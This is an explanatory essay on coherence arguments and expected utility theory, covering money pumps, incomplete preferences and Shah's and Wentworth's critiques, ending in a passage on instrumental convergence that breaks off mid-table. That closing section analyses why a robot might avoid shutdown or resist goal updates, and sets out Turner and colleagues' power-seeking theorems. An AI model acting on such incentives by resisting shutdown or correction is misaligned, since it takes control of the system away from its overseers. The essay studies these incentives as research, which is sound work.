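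She still loses money on a different series of offers, even if she knows the whole series from the start. She can first buy an onion slice for a penny. If she declines, she can have pineapple for free. If she declines that too, she can choose between onion and mushroom, also for free. At the last choice she would take mushroom, so at the second offer she would take pineapple, and her first choice is in effect between pineapple and an onion slice that costs a penny. She buys the onion, which she could have had for free by declining twice. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the axioms with money pumps of this stricter kind, which work on agents who know what offers are coming.

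Yudkowsky applies the same idea to exchange rates. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges would explain all three trades.

A hospital administrator called Robert has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If his choices don't fit a single price per life, he could save more people by moving money from one use to another. Yudkowsky makes an exception for options that cost more than what is left of the budget. Robert doesn't need to have a price in mind. If he accepts every option under $500,000 per life and rejects every option over $600,000, and no options fall in between, any price in that range fits his behaviour.

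Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. He adds that if a powerful AI goes in circles too subtle for humans to notice, it will still look coherent to us.

### What the theorems assume

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem establishes the general claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem assume their axioms and do not involve losses. Dutch book arguments construct sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

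Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. It states that a rule for choosing actions based on observations avoids being dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of nonzero probabilities. Yudkowsky says his own sketches are not proofs and names this theorem as the real argument behind them. But the theorem assumes that agents can already rank the results of their actions in every circumstance. It cannot support completeness and transitivity, because they are among its premises.

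Part of this dispute is about the word "theorem". Suppose an agent would pay up to A(x, y) to move from situation x to situation y, where a negative number means that it demands payment, and suppose the prices along any round trip never add up to more than zero. Then if the agent would pay to go from x to y and from y to z, it must demand payment to go from z back to x, since the three prices can't total more than zero. One of Thornley's critics offered this as a coherence theorem, and it does derive a fact about preferences from the absence of money pumps. But it rules out only cyclic preferences, and it assumes that the agent has a price for every move and can therefore already compare any two situations. Thornley and his critic agreed on the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or had merely left an assumption unstated.

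### Lisbon or Oslo

Thornley mainly disputes completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose a woman has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo. Lisbon is better for her career and Oslo is better for her family, and she has no fixed rate for trading career against family. She prefers one job to another only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one.

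| Option | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 10 | 4 |
| Lisbon with a pay cut | 9 | 4 |
| Oslo | 4 | 10 |

She prefers Lisbon to Lisbon with a pay cut, but she has no preference between Oslo and either of them. If she were indifferent between Lisbon and Oslo, she would prefer Oslo to Lisbon with the pay cut. Instead, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and any such gap violates completeness. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that removing completeness from a standard set of axioms leaves an agent with a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one. Her set includes the career utility, the family utility and every weighted average of the two.

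The money pump against her has two steps. She holds the Lisbon offer and can swap it for Oslo. She may agree, since she doesn't prefer Lisbon to Oslo. She can then swap Oslo for Lisbon with a pay cut, and she may agree again, since she doesn't prefer Oslo to that. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with the offer she started with, at a lower salary.

Her preferences permit both swaps but don't require either. Thornley therefore proposes that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. She has turned down Lisbon, so under this rule she can't take the Lisbon job with a pay cut, and she keeps Oslo. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she didn't prefer the worse Lisbon job to Oslo.

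The rule never forces an agent to take an option it likes less if the agent knows the offers in advance, can reason backwards and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the rule forbids B because B is worse than A, which the agent turned down earlier, and the agent has to take C even though it prefers B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Every option still available is then worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned A down.

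The rule does make choices depend on the past. A colleague with the same preferences who starts with the Oslo job and has never had an earlier offer from Lisbon may swap it for the lower-paid Lisbon job. This conflicts with Hammond's principle that an agent's choice should depend only on what is still available. Anyone who accepts that principle will regard the rule as cheating, and by Hammond's theorem the principle implies completeness as well as transitivity and independence.

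Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, generalises the rule. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable by its present preferences and avoids any that it earlier ranked below another of them. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, whether it is naive or sophisticated. For a resolute agent, which keeps to its first plan, this follows almost by definition. The preferences may be incomplete and even intransitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The proofs also cover uncertainty, but for a naive agent they require that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

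Gaps in an agent's preferences do not leave it free to choose anything under risk. Suppose a fair coin has decided which of two sealed envelopes contains the Lisbon contract and which contains the Oslo one, and the first envelope also contains $100. Whichever way the coin fell, the woman has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes, because adding $100 to one contract does not make her prefer it to the other. But the first envelope gives her an even chance of either contract plus $100, while the second gives her an even chance of either contract alone. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that rationality requires her to prefer the first envelope.

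### Does the gap close by itself?

If an agent can avoid losses only by behaving as if its preferences were complete, the gap makes little practical difference. Suppose the woman is now in Oslo, and a coin toss will decide which of two changes her employer offers. If it lands heads, she can have a promotion that adds 10 to her career score and takes 1 from her family score. If it lands tails, she can have shorter hours, which add 10 to her family score and take 1 from her career score. Neither change is better on both counts, so if she judges the offer by itself after the toss, she may refuse it, whichever one it is.

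But a policy of refusing both changes is a mistake. Before the toss, she strictly prefers to accept whichever change comes up, because that raises both scores by 4.5 on average. She could also accept only the promotion, which adds 5 to her expected career score and takes 0.5 from her expected family score. She has no preference between this policy and accepting whichever change comes up.

Each surviving policy maximises some weighted average of the two scores. Accepting both changes is best with equal weights, and accepting only the promotion is best if career has more than 10/11 of the weight. In general, if she can also choose between policies at random, any policy that no other policy beats maximises some weighted average. Robert was in the same position, since his choices had to fit some price per life but nothing determined which price.

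The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a related objection in reply to Petersen. He described the agent as picking a plan at the start and then acting as though it had complete preferences that match the plan. On this view, the agent's preferences still become complete under Petersen's rule, but they do so all at once, at the start.

Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we cannot infer that it prefers hay, since it might go to the water if offered the same choice again. Petersen wants to preserve the set of plans that are acceptable at the outset, because an agent with several acceptable plans has no motive to make one of them more likely than another.

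Both descriptions are accurate. A single utility function may be enough to predict what one agent will do after it has settled on a plan, but predicting which plan it will settle on, or whether it would pay to switch plans before starting, requires knowing about the gap.

Unforeseen offers create a further problem. If the woman turns down Lisbon for Oslo and then unexpectedly gets the lower-paid Lisbon offer, the rule requires her to keep Oslo, although she has no preference between the two. The worry is that repeated choices will close gaps in an agent's preferences in this way. Petersen calls this trammelling and proves a limit on it. If the options are sorted into groups so that the agent can compare everything within a group and nothing across groups, it will always have at least as many options that it can choose between freely as there are groups, however many unforeseen offers it gets.

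This sorting is not always possible. If a job in Rome is better for career and family than the jobs in Lisbon and Oslo, it is comparable with each of them, even though they are not comparable with each other. The limit therefore does not apply to a set of jobs that includes the one in Rome. Petersen's analysis of unforeseen options also leaves out chance events.

### A switch thrown twice

Yudkowsky argues for independence by turning a version of Allais's puzzle into a money pump. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. As in the original puzzle, no utility function on money fits both preferences.

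Suppose a switch can point to A, a certain $1 million, or to B, a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. A fair coin will be tossed. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails he gets whatever the switch points to. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A gives him a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. He prefers B, so he pays a penny to move the switch. The coin lands tails. Now that A is a certain $1 million again, he prefers it to B and pays another penny to move the switch back.

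A player who foresees the second payment will not make the first. But if the switch starts at B, he is in the same position as the coffee robot that would pay to disable plan A. He would give a penny to have someone weld the switch in place, although he could leave it alone for free.

A resolute player leaves it alone and loses no pennies, but after tails he has to take a 90 per cent chance even though he would then prefer the certain million. Gustafsson objects to resolute choice because it can require this. He also defends Decision-Tree Separability, a principle much like Hammond's.

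Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that Thornley's and Petersen's work gives strong reason to doubt that principle. The reason is considerable in the case of the completeness axiom, because the woman with the job offers avoids every loss without ever taking something she likes less. The resolute gambler does take something he likes less, so rejecting the principle to escape the money pump for independence has a greater drawback.

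Independence also has defences that don't use money pumps. Pruss (2023), in *Independence axiom*, derives it from simpler conditions on lotteries, one of which is that if both parts of a mixture get better, the mixture does not get worse. Somebody with Allais's preferences already rejects this condition. Suppose they have an even chance of nothing or the 90 per cent gamble. If the nothing is improved to a penny and the gamble to a certain million, they like the new mixture less than the old one. Pruss's argument also assumes completeness and transitivity, and Gustafsson's money pumps for independence assume completeness too.

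### Would an AI avoid exploitation?

AI Impacts suggests that exploitability pushes an agent towards coherence without outside help only under certain conditions. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may lie in the logical relations between many preferences, and the likely losses must be large enough to make this a priority. The agent must also be able to change its own preferences and must treat the loss as a reason to do so. The diner approved of every swap, so she might instead decide that paying a penny to end up where she started is fine.

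AI Impacts still expects some pressure towards coherence, but possibly so little that it often makes no difference. If an agent does become more coherent, its preferences will probably stay close to what they were. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to acquire an unrelated desire. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes that developers could also apply this pressure through training, by directly reducing violations of the axioms without specifying the resulting objective.

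A money pump also works only if someone runs it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by David Laibson and Leeat Yariv, who argue that competitive markets eliminate traders who live off money pumps and so protect people with incoherent preferences. They also cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who examined in 2023 whether AI will avoid exploitation and argued that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have considerable disadvantages and only limited benefits. If so, an advanced system might do better to tolerate some exploitable preferences than to remove them all.

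Obeying the axioms can also take too much computation. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Modibo Camara showed in 2022 that agents can compute choices that fit the axioms in reasonable time for some simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others. For the others, an agent can either approximate the best choice and break the axioms, or obey the axioms and give up even approximately good results by its original utility function. This is a reason against exact coherence, but an agent that approximates is still trying to maximise one utility function, and Yudkowsky had already allowed for such agents.

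Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether we should want AI systems to have complete preferences. People often have no settled way to weigh one value against another, for instance when they compare careers. An assistant with a complete ranking might steer its user towards the career it ranked highest before the user had formed a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather build tools that are coherent within a task and have no preferences between tasks.

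One might try to build such a tool by giving it a reward R(s, c) that depends on the state s and the context c, such as the user's current request. But if the system adds up its rewards over a whole trajectory, its utility is

U = Σ R(sₜ, cₜ)

and it gains by getting into contexts that pay well. If an easy request earns 1 and a hard one earns 0.5 on average, the assistant has an incentive to talk its user into asking for easy things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the system have complete preferences only between trajectories with the same contexts at the same times, and gaps between all others. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale, and they accept that there may be ways to make a fully coherent agent safe.

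### Which axioms are expensive to break?

The argument against circles of strict preference is the strongest. The diner loses her penny even when she knows every offer in advance, as long as she values the penny and decides at each point based on what lies ahead. The argument for full transitivity is weaker. An agent may be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but have a gap between A and C. This violates transitivity without creating a circle that contains a strict preference, so Petersen's rule still protects the agent from loss.

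An agent with complete preferences that violates independence must either risk paying for what it could have had free or stick to plans it no longer likes. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and continuity also assume completeness. But completeness is the axiom with the weakest argument, since the woman with the job offers can avoid a loss just by remembering that she turned down Lisbon.

If a competent agent's choices must not depend on options that are no longer available, Hammond's theorem implies every axiom of expected utility except continuity. If they may, an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid every sure loss. Some defenders of expected utility reply that for any capable agent with gaps, one could build an equally capable agent without them, and that the second agent would often be simpler. This is a reason to expect advanced AI systems to have complete preferences,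 but it is a claim about what people are likely to build, which money pump arguments cannot establish.

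## If any behaviour maximises some utility, what does a utility over end states rule out?

Coherence arguments are supposed to show that capable agents will behave like expected utility maximisers. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that this conclusion may exclude nothing, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Take a robot that lies on the floor and twitches, and define a utility function on trajectories:

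u(τ) = 1 if every action in τ is one that the robot's policy prescribes at that point

u(τ) = 0 otherwise

The robot always follows its own policy, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible. That makes it a perfect expected utility maximiser. The same is true of a robot that always takes whichever option is labelled "A".

Shah's version awarded a point at every step for the prescribed action. This works if runs never end, but it can fail if they do. Suppose the robot's first prescribed twitch unplugs it, ending the run with one point. If it instead lay still for one step and then twitched as prescribed for ten, it would earn ten points. To make the policy optimal, we must stop awarding points once the robot departs from it.

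A robot with the goal of twitching as often as possible would have a reason to guard its power supply, since a broken robot can't twitch. Shah's robot has no such reason, because if it breaks down, the trajectory with utility 1 includes the breakdown.

Shah was objecting to the argument that a superintelligent system will look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and will therefore pursue some goal in ways that endanger people. The twitching robot is a counterexample, because it maximises expected utility and endangers nobody. He later added that any good argument for danger should also work in a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything. In such a world, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes, and it would be odd if transitivity alone made a machine dangerous. He thought people were likely to build goal-directed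 systems, but he regarded this as a claim about people and engineering that no theorem about preferences supports.

### How finely may one describe an option?

Decision theorists already knew this problem in another form. The contradiction in Allais's puzzle disappears if we treat "$0 after turning down a certain $2400" as an outcome of its own. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather go to Rome than to the mountains, because mountaineering frightens him. But he would rather go to the mountains than stay at home, because staying at home when he could go to the mountains would be cowardly.

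Maurice's preferences seem to go in a circle. He can reply that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome and staying at home when he could have gone to the mountains are different options, and that the second is more shameful. That makes four options instead of three, and his preferences among them no longer form a circle.

If this reply is always available, nobody's choices can be inconsistent. Any two choices take place at different times and against different alternatives, so one can always deny that the same option came up twice. Broome answered that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier, who discussed the problem in 1996, proposed roughly that we ask people whether they were drawing such distinctions. On his proposal, if Maurice never thought about cowardice, his preferences are circular.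 Neither answer helps an observer who sees only behaviour and has no view on what it is rational to want.

The diner who paid to swap pizzas in a circle can use Maurice's defence too. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes imagines a customer who keeps paying a cent to exchange pineapple pizza for mushroom and another to exchange it back, because he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen and doesn't care about the pizza. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris.

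Now suppose the customer's utilities depend only on the condition of the restaurant at closing time. The waiter has stopped running by then, and the customer has the pizza he started with but less money. If he values money at all, his behaviour is a mistake.

### A theorem about final states

John Wentworth and David Lorell published a small theorem in 2024 that shows what behaviour a utility over end states rules out. Time runs in steps from 0 to T. At each step the agent sees the complete state of the world and picks an action, which together with the state determines the next state. Only the state at time T has utility. The agent's policy may depend only on the current state and the time. A policy is optimal if, from every state at every step, it leads to the best final state still reachable.

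Every policy is optimal if the utility function assigns the same number to all final states. According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only for such a function, and these are exactly the policies whose revealed preferences conflict across all the final states.

Suppose an agent could move from any state to any other in one step, but always stays where it is. The only utility over end states that fits this behaviour gives every state the same value. When the agent starts in A, it stays there although it could have moved to B, so A must have at least as much utility as B. When it starts in B, B must likewise have at least as much utility as A. The two are therefore equal, and the same argument applies to every pair of states. Under Shah's construction, this agent would still count as a perfect maximiser.

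The coffee robot is a less extreme case. It has a cup, and there are two steps left. At the end, the cup will be in the kitchen, room 12 or room 14. If the robot is still in the kitchen after the first step, it has no time to leave.

| Step | Robot's position | Where it could go | Where it goes | What optimality requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Kitchen | Kitchen, north stairs, south stairs | North stairs | u(12) ≥ u(kitchen) and u(12) ≥ u(14) |
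| Second | North stairs | Room 12, room 14 | Room 12 | u(12) ≥ u(14) |
| Second | South stairs | Room 12, room 14 | Room 14 | u(14) ≥ u(12) |

The robot picks room 12 over room 14 from one staircase and room 14 over room 12 from the other, so the two rooms must have the same utility. The kitchen can still have a lower utility. If both rooms have utility 1 and the kitchen has utility 0, the policy is optimal. An observer could reasonably conclude that the robot wants the cup out of the kitchen and doesn't mind where it goes.

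Now suppose the robot may also start on a landing, from which it can go to the north stairs or back to the kitchen. If it heads for the stairs, the same utilities still fit. If it goes back to the kitchen, then u(kitchen) ≥ u(12). The table already requires u(12) ≥ u(kitchen), so only a uniform utility function, which gives all three endings the same utility, still fits.

To prove the theorem in general, let F(s, t) be the final state that the policy reaches from state s at time t. If the agent could have moved from s to s′ at that point, then an optimal policy must satisfy

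u(F(s, t)) ≥ u(F(s′, t + 1))

and we can say that the policy reveals a preference for F(s, t) over F(s′, t + 1), or at least that it treats F(s, t) as no worse. A policy that satisfies all these inequalities is optimal, by backward induction. At the last step, they require the agent to pick the best final state available. If the policy is optimal from time t + 1 onwards, then u(F(s′, t + 1)) is the value of s′, and the inequality at time t requires the agent to move to the most valuable state it can reach.

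Suppose that chains of revealed preferences run in both directions between every pair of final states X and Y. Then u(X) ≥ u(Y) ≥ u(X), so all final states have the same utility. This is the conflict in the theorem. It includes cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, as well as direct reversals like the robot's.

If some pair of final states lacks such chains, then grouping together final states that have chains between them in both directions gives at least two groups. Revealed preferences between groups can't form a circle, because all the groups in the circle would then be one group. We can therefore number the groups so that a preferred group always has a higher number. If each final state's utility is its group's number, every inequality holds and the utilities are not uniform, which completes the proof.

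The result still holds approximately if the policy makes small mistakes. If the policy can fall short of the best reachable utility by up to ε, the choices on the two staircases imply that the utilities of the two rooms differ by at most ε, but these differences can add up along a chain.

Nobody in this example offers the robot a trade or tries to exploit it. Wentworth and Lorell think this answers the complaint that nobody runs money pumps in real life, since a building with two staircases is enough to expose the conflict. But the theorem does not show that the robot loses anything. The woman with job offers in Lisbon and Oslo has no preference between Oslo and either version of the Lisbon job. If she picks Oslo at least once and Lisbon at least once in each comparison, only a utility function that gives all three jobs the same utility fits her choices, although she can still avoid every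 sure loss. Wentworth and Lorell's notion of coherence concerns revealed preferences, so it can't distinguish a gap in her preferences from indifference.

### When routes do not meet

The theorem assumes that the agent receives no rewards along the way. If the agent can receive rewards at earlier steps, we can make any policy optimal by rewarding the actions it prescribes heavily enough to outweigh all later rewards. So the theorem restricts behaviour only during periods when actions matter only for the outcomes they lead to. For a robot that receives a reward once an hour, the theorem restricts what the robot does within each hour.

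The theorem also depends on the agent seeing everything. Chance events are fairly easy to add, but hidden facts break the proof, because the agent then has to choose by its beliefs. Suppose the robot wants to leave the cup with whoever ordered it, and it hears a voice that seems to come from room 12 when it is on the north stairs and from room 14 when it is on the south stairs. It may go to different rooms with the same goal because its beliefs differ. To tell whether its preferences conflict, an observer would have to know what it believed each time. Wentworth and Lorell consider the lack of uncertainty the main way in which their theorem is a toy.

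Byrnes also noted that the theorem doesn't rule out any behaviour if the agent always starts in the same place and only one path leads to each ending. Whatever the agent does, we can then suppose that it wanted the ending it got. The cup robot's preferences conflicted only because both staircases lead to the same two rooms.

Adding the past to the state has the same effect. If "cup in room 12 by the north stairs" and "cup in room 12 by the south stairs" are different endings, the robot no longer faces the same choice on both staircases. If the state also records where the robot started, the three endings become eight. Its policy leads to two of them, one from the kitchen and one from the landing. If we give these two utility 1 and the other six utility 0, which is equivalent to Shah's construction, the policy is optimal again, including the pointless trip from the landing back to the kitchen.

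If the laws of physics are reversible, the final state of the world records everything that led to it. A preference never to use one's little finger then corresponds, in principle, to some absurdly complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. Byrnes considers this an irrelevant technicality, because many different routes lead to the same state as far as anyone can measure. He gives the example of an agent that cares what a ledger of its actions contains in 2050. It can do whatever it likes for 25 years and then hack the ledger. If the ledger were impossible to alter, Byrnes would rather say that the agent had preferences about trajectories and that the ledger was a way of building them in. Wentworth and Lorell's agent also has to see the entire state, which no real agent could do if the state included every molecule.

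A utility over end states rules out any behaviour only if the description of an end state omits enough detail that different routes can lead to the same one. For the cup robot, the description must include the room but not the stairs.

### Conflict on the inside

Grace accepts Shah's observation that any behaviour fits some utility function, but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant to what AI systems will do. The observation means only that coherence doesn't completely rule out any behaviour. Coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

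Her second point is that an agent can look coherent without being so. In her example, an assistant bot offers to buy a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for roughly what it could have had for $5. An observer can always suppose that the bot wanted this exact sequence, but the bot may instead have preferences for a membership, for a better membership and for money, and weigh them differently in each comparison. If so, it is giving money away by its own standards and has a reason to change.

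Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but we would expect the second couple to drive off eventually.

An agent might resolve such a conflict itself, its makers might resolve it, or less conflicted agents might outcompete it. Grace thinks each process would usually make agents more goal-directed in the ordinary sense, because conflict is wasteful. A company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities spends much of its effort undoing its own recent work. She also thinks these processes would rarely produce a robot that values one exact series of twitches, since AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about things such as money,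 points and clicks.

This argument depends on preferences that exist apart from behaviour, and it is often unclear what in a machine would count as a preference. If the twitching robot is a random number generator wired to some motors, it has no inner conflict. Grace concedes that coherence arguments may not apply to such systems. She also doesn't know how strong the force towards coherence is. A few hundred thousand years have not made humans coherent, since we still give inconsistent answers to Allais's puzzle.

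One of her own examples shows how pressure to change can come from outside the agent. An AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays isn't incoherent, and it has no internal reason to change. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the AI then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted money. Since the owner cares about balls and money but not about what day it is, she has a reason to change the AI.

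### Is the utility function any use?

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* excludes the twitching robot in a different way. He calls a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected utility maximiser. We could predict the robot with a program that repeatedly prints "twitch", or with one that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement with the highest utility under a function that favours what the robot actually does. The second program would be longer and no more accurate. A chess program, however, is usually much easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

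In the cup robot example, the utility function over eight histories only lists what the robot does, so we can't learn anything new from it. The description "rooms are worth 1 and the kitchen 0" is short, and it also lets us predict what the robot will do from starting places we haven't seen yet.

Shah replied that this standard is too broad. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, but they needn't fear that it will take over the world. Fernandez's other version of the test, which looks for the shortest program that predicts the system, depends less on who is doing the predicting, though it still depends on the programming language, up to a constant. Another commenter objected that the test is of little use because, to find out whether a proposed AI is best described as a maximiser, we would have to work out how it behaves,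 and by then we could check directly whether it would deceive us.

Shah also considered Fernandez's view compatible with his own. He wanted people to start their arguments about AI risk from goal-directedness, and Fernandez does.

### What training removes

The dispute started again in 2026, when Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on Shah's post that its objection missed how the original argument works. If developers train an AI in almost any environment that grades later outcomes, strategies that go round in circles will get lower grades, just as natural selection has worked against animals that waste energy going in circles. An AI could in theory have an overwhelming preference for trajectories that contain circular trades, but training would remove that preference.

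A reply divided this argument into two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason still to be given. The second is that a highly competent agent of this kind will behave in the ways that worry people. On this reading, Shah's point was only that the second part is not enough without the first. The commenter agreed that training on outcomes is a good reason to accept the first part, and even expected powerful future AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But this is a prediction about what developers will do and what training will produce, and no theorem guarantees it. The commenter thought the lack of a guarantee was important for anyone trying to build AI systems that also care about other things.

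The same commenter imagined a pretend stock market in a class of unruly teenagers who don't care about ending the lesson with lots of fake money and trade to make the prices show their favourite numbers. The market would be full of obvious opportunities for profit that nobody takes. Another commenter answered that these pupils would soon run out of money and leave the trading to more coherent players. That is plausible, but it relies on two assumptions about the classroom, that at least a few pupils want to make a profit and that nobody hands out more fake money.

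Both sides can accept that grading outcomes puts pressure on behaviour, but how much behaviour it removes depends on what the grades measure. Suppose trainers grade the cup robot only on whether the cup has left the kitchen in time. The trip from the landing back to the kitchen gets a low grade, so training should remove it. Choosing room 12 from one staircase and room 14 from the other gets full marks each time, so the grades create no pressure to change it. A preference for the north stairs would also survive, as long as both staircases get the cup out in time. If the north stairs sometimes made the robot late, that preference would lower its grades.

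## What does caring about end states make an agent do along the way?

A coffee robot whose utilities depend only on how the delivery ends places no value on a full battery in itself, but it recharges because a full battery raises the chance of a clean delivery. Recharging is an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps to reach outcomes the agent prefers for their own sake. A robot that had to water the plants or empty the bins would recharge too.

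The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that some instrumental goals help with a very wide range of final goals. If so, we can expect many intelligent agents to pursue them, even if we know nothing about their final goals. This claim is called the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom's list of these instrumental goals includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources.

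Self-preservation is the simplest case. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The coffee robot's prospects at the junction were worth 0.875. If somebody switches it off there and nobody else brings the coffee, its prospects fall to 0, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even though its utility function doesn't mention survival. That reason disappears if the person switching it off promises to send a newer robot that always delivers cleanly.

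The agent keeps its goals for a similar reason, which is why the coffee robot avoided the junction when it would have received a software update there. The robot compares its options before the update, using the utilities it has then, and by those utilities the update is a loss. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. That may be right about agents that have already changed, but the robot makes its choice before the update.

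### One ending against three

To say what "most" final goals favour, we need some way to count them. Suppose a caretaker in the lobby is about to switch the robot off. The robot can let him, or drive past him and settle in room 12, 14 or 16. We don't know its utilities, so we draw one for each of these four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution from 0 to 1. Ties have probability zero, and each end state is equally likely to have the highest utility. The robot therefore lets the caretaker switch it off with probability 1/4 and drives past him with probability 3/4.

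We have not assumed that the robot wants to survive. "Off" gets its utility in the same way as the rooms do, and one robot in four prefers it to all of them. More robots drive past because doing so lets them choose among three rooms. If a faulty lift took the robot to one of the rooms at random, driving past would be worth only the average of their utilities. The robot would then be equally likely to prefer either option, given the uniform distribution or any other that is symmetric about its average.

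We can also ask how much risk the robot would accept. Suppose driving past fails with probability p, in which case the caretaker takes the robot apart. This fifth ending also gets a uniform random utility. Since the utility of "off" is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below any number in that range is the number itself. The chance that the robot makes the attempt is therefore the attempt's average value. The best of three uniform utilities averages 3/4 and a single one averages 1/2, so this is

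(1 − p) · 3/4 + p · 1/2 = 3/4 − p/4

When the chance of failure, p, is 90 per cent, the robot still makes the attempt with probability 0.525. But if the robot is sure to give the fifth ending a utility of 0, the probability of an attempt is only 3/4 · (1 − p), which is below one half when p is above 1/3.

We calculated these figures by assuming that each ending is equally likely to be the one the robot wants. An engineer who trained the robot to stop when asked has evidence against this, and should use that evidence instead of the figure of 3/4. The figures also depend on how we count the endings. If we count the two ends of each room separately, six endings require driving past and one doesn't, so the probability of driving past rises to 6/7. If every robot anyone might build would be indifferent between the three rooms, they count as one ending, and the probability falls to 1/2.

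### Swapping rewards between states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes the counting argument precise for Markov decision processes in which each state has a reward and the agent follows an optimal policy. Swapping a reward function's rewards between states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions called its orbit. A tendency holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as oppose it. This definition does not require choosing a probability distribution over rewards.

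In the caretaker example, we can assign the utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four endings in 24 ways. "Off" has the highest utility in six of them, and one of the rooms has it in the other 18. These counts are the same for any four different numbers.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get reward from there onwards:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

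V\*(s, γ) is the value of the state under an optimal policy, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the present state's reward, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With uniform random rewards, a state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2. A state from which it can pick one of three rooms and stay there has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

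The theorems compare what an agent can do after each of two actions, say going left and going right. Suppose that everything it can do after going left has a counterpart after going right, where it may also have further options, and that it can't cross from one side to the other later. Whenever a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of matching states gives one that makes right better. So left is never better under more reward functions than right is.

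A further result is that when an agent maximises average reward over an endless run, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, unless there are very few other places to settle. Only the states where it settles matter to such an agent, and a shutdown state is just one option. In Pac-Man, for instance, an agent that runs into a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, whereas one that stays alive can settle into thousands of different patterns. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

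Turner and colleagues point out that their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the environment, and trained policies are rarely optimal. A theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result on power to nearly optimal policies. Chance events can also break the match between the two sets of options that the theorems compare. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the theorems generally don't apply where there is chance, or in states where the agent can take an action and then reverse it.

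The vote also weights every arrangement of rewards equally, although designers are more likely to specify some than others. The theorem about average reward concerns where agents settle, which may not show how they get there. In one of the paper's environments, gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

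### Endings, routes and commands

In the caretaker example, the answer depends on what the robot's utilities rank. Suppose that after driving past the caretaker, the robot makes three moves. For each move it picks one of the three rooms, including any room it is already in. If it lets the caretaker switch it off, it stays off.

| What the utilities rank | Possibilities if switched off | Possibilities if it drives past | Chance that driving past is best |
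|---|---|---|---|
| End states | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
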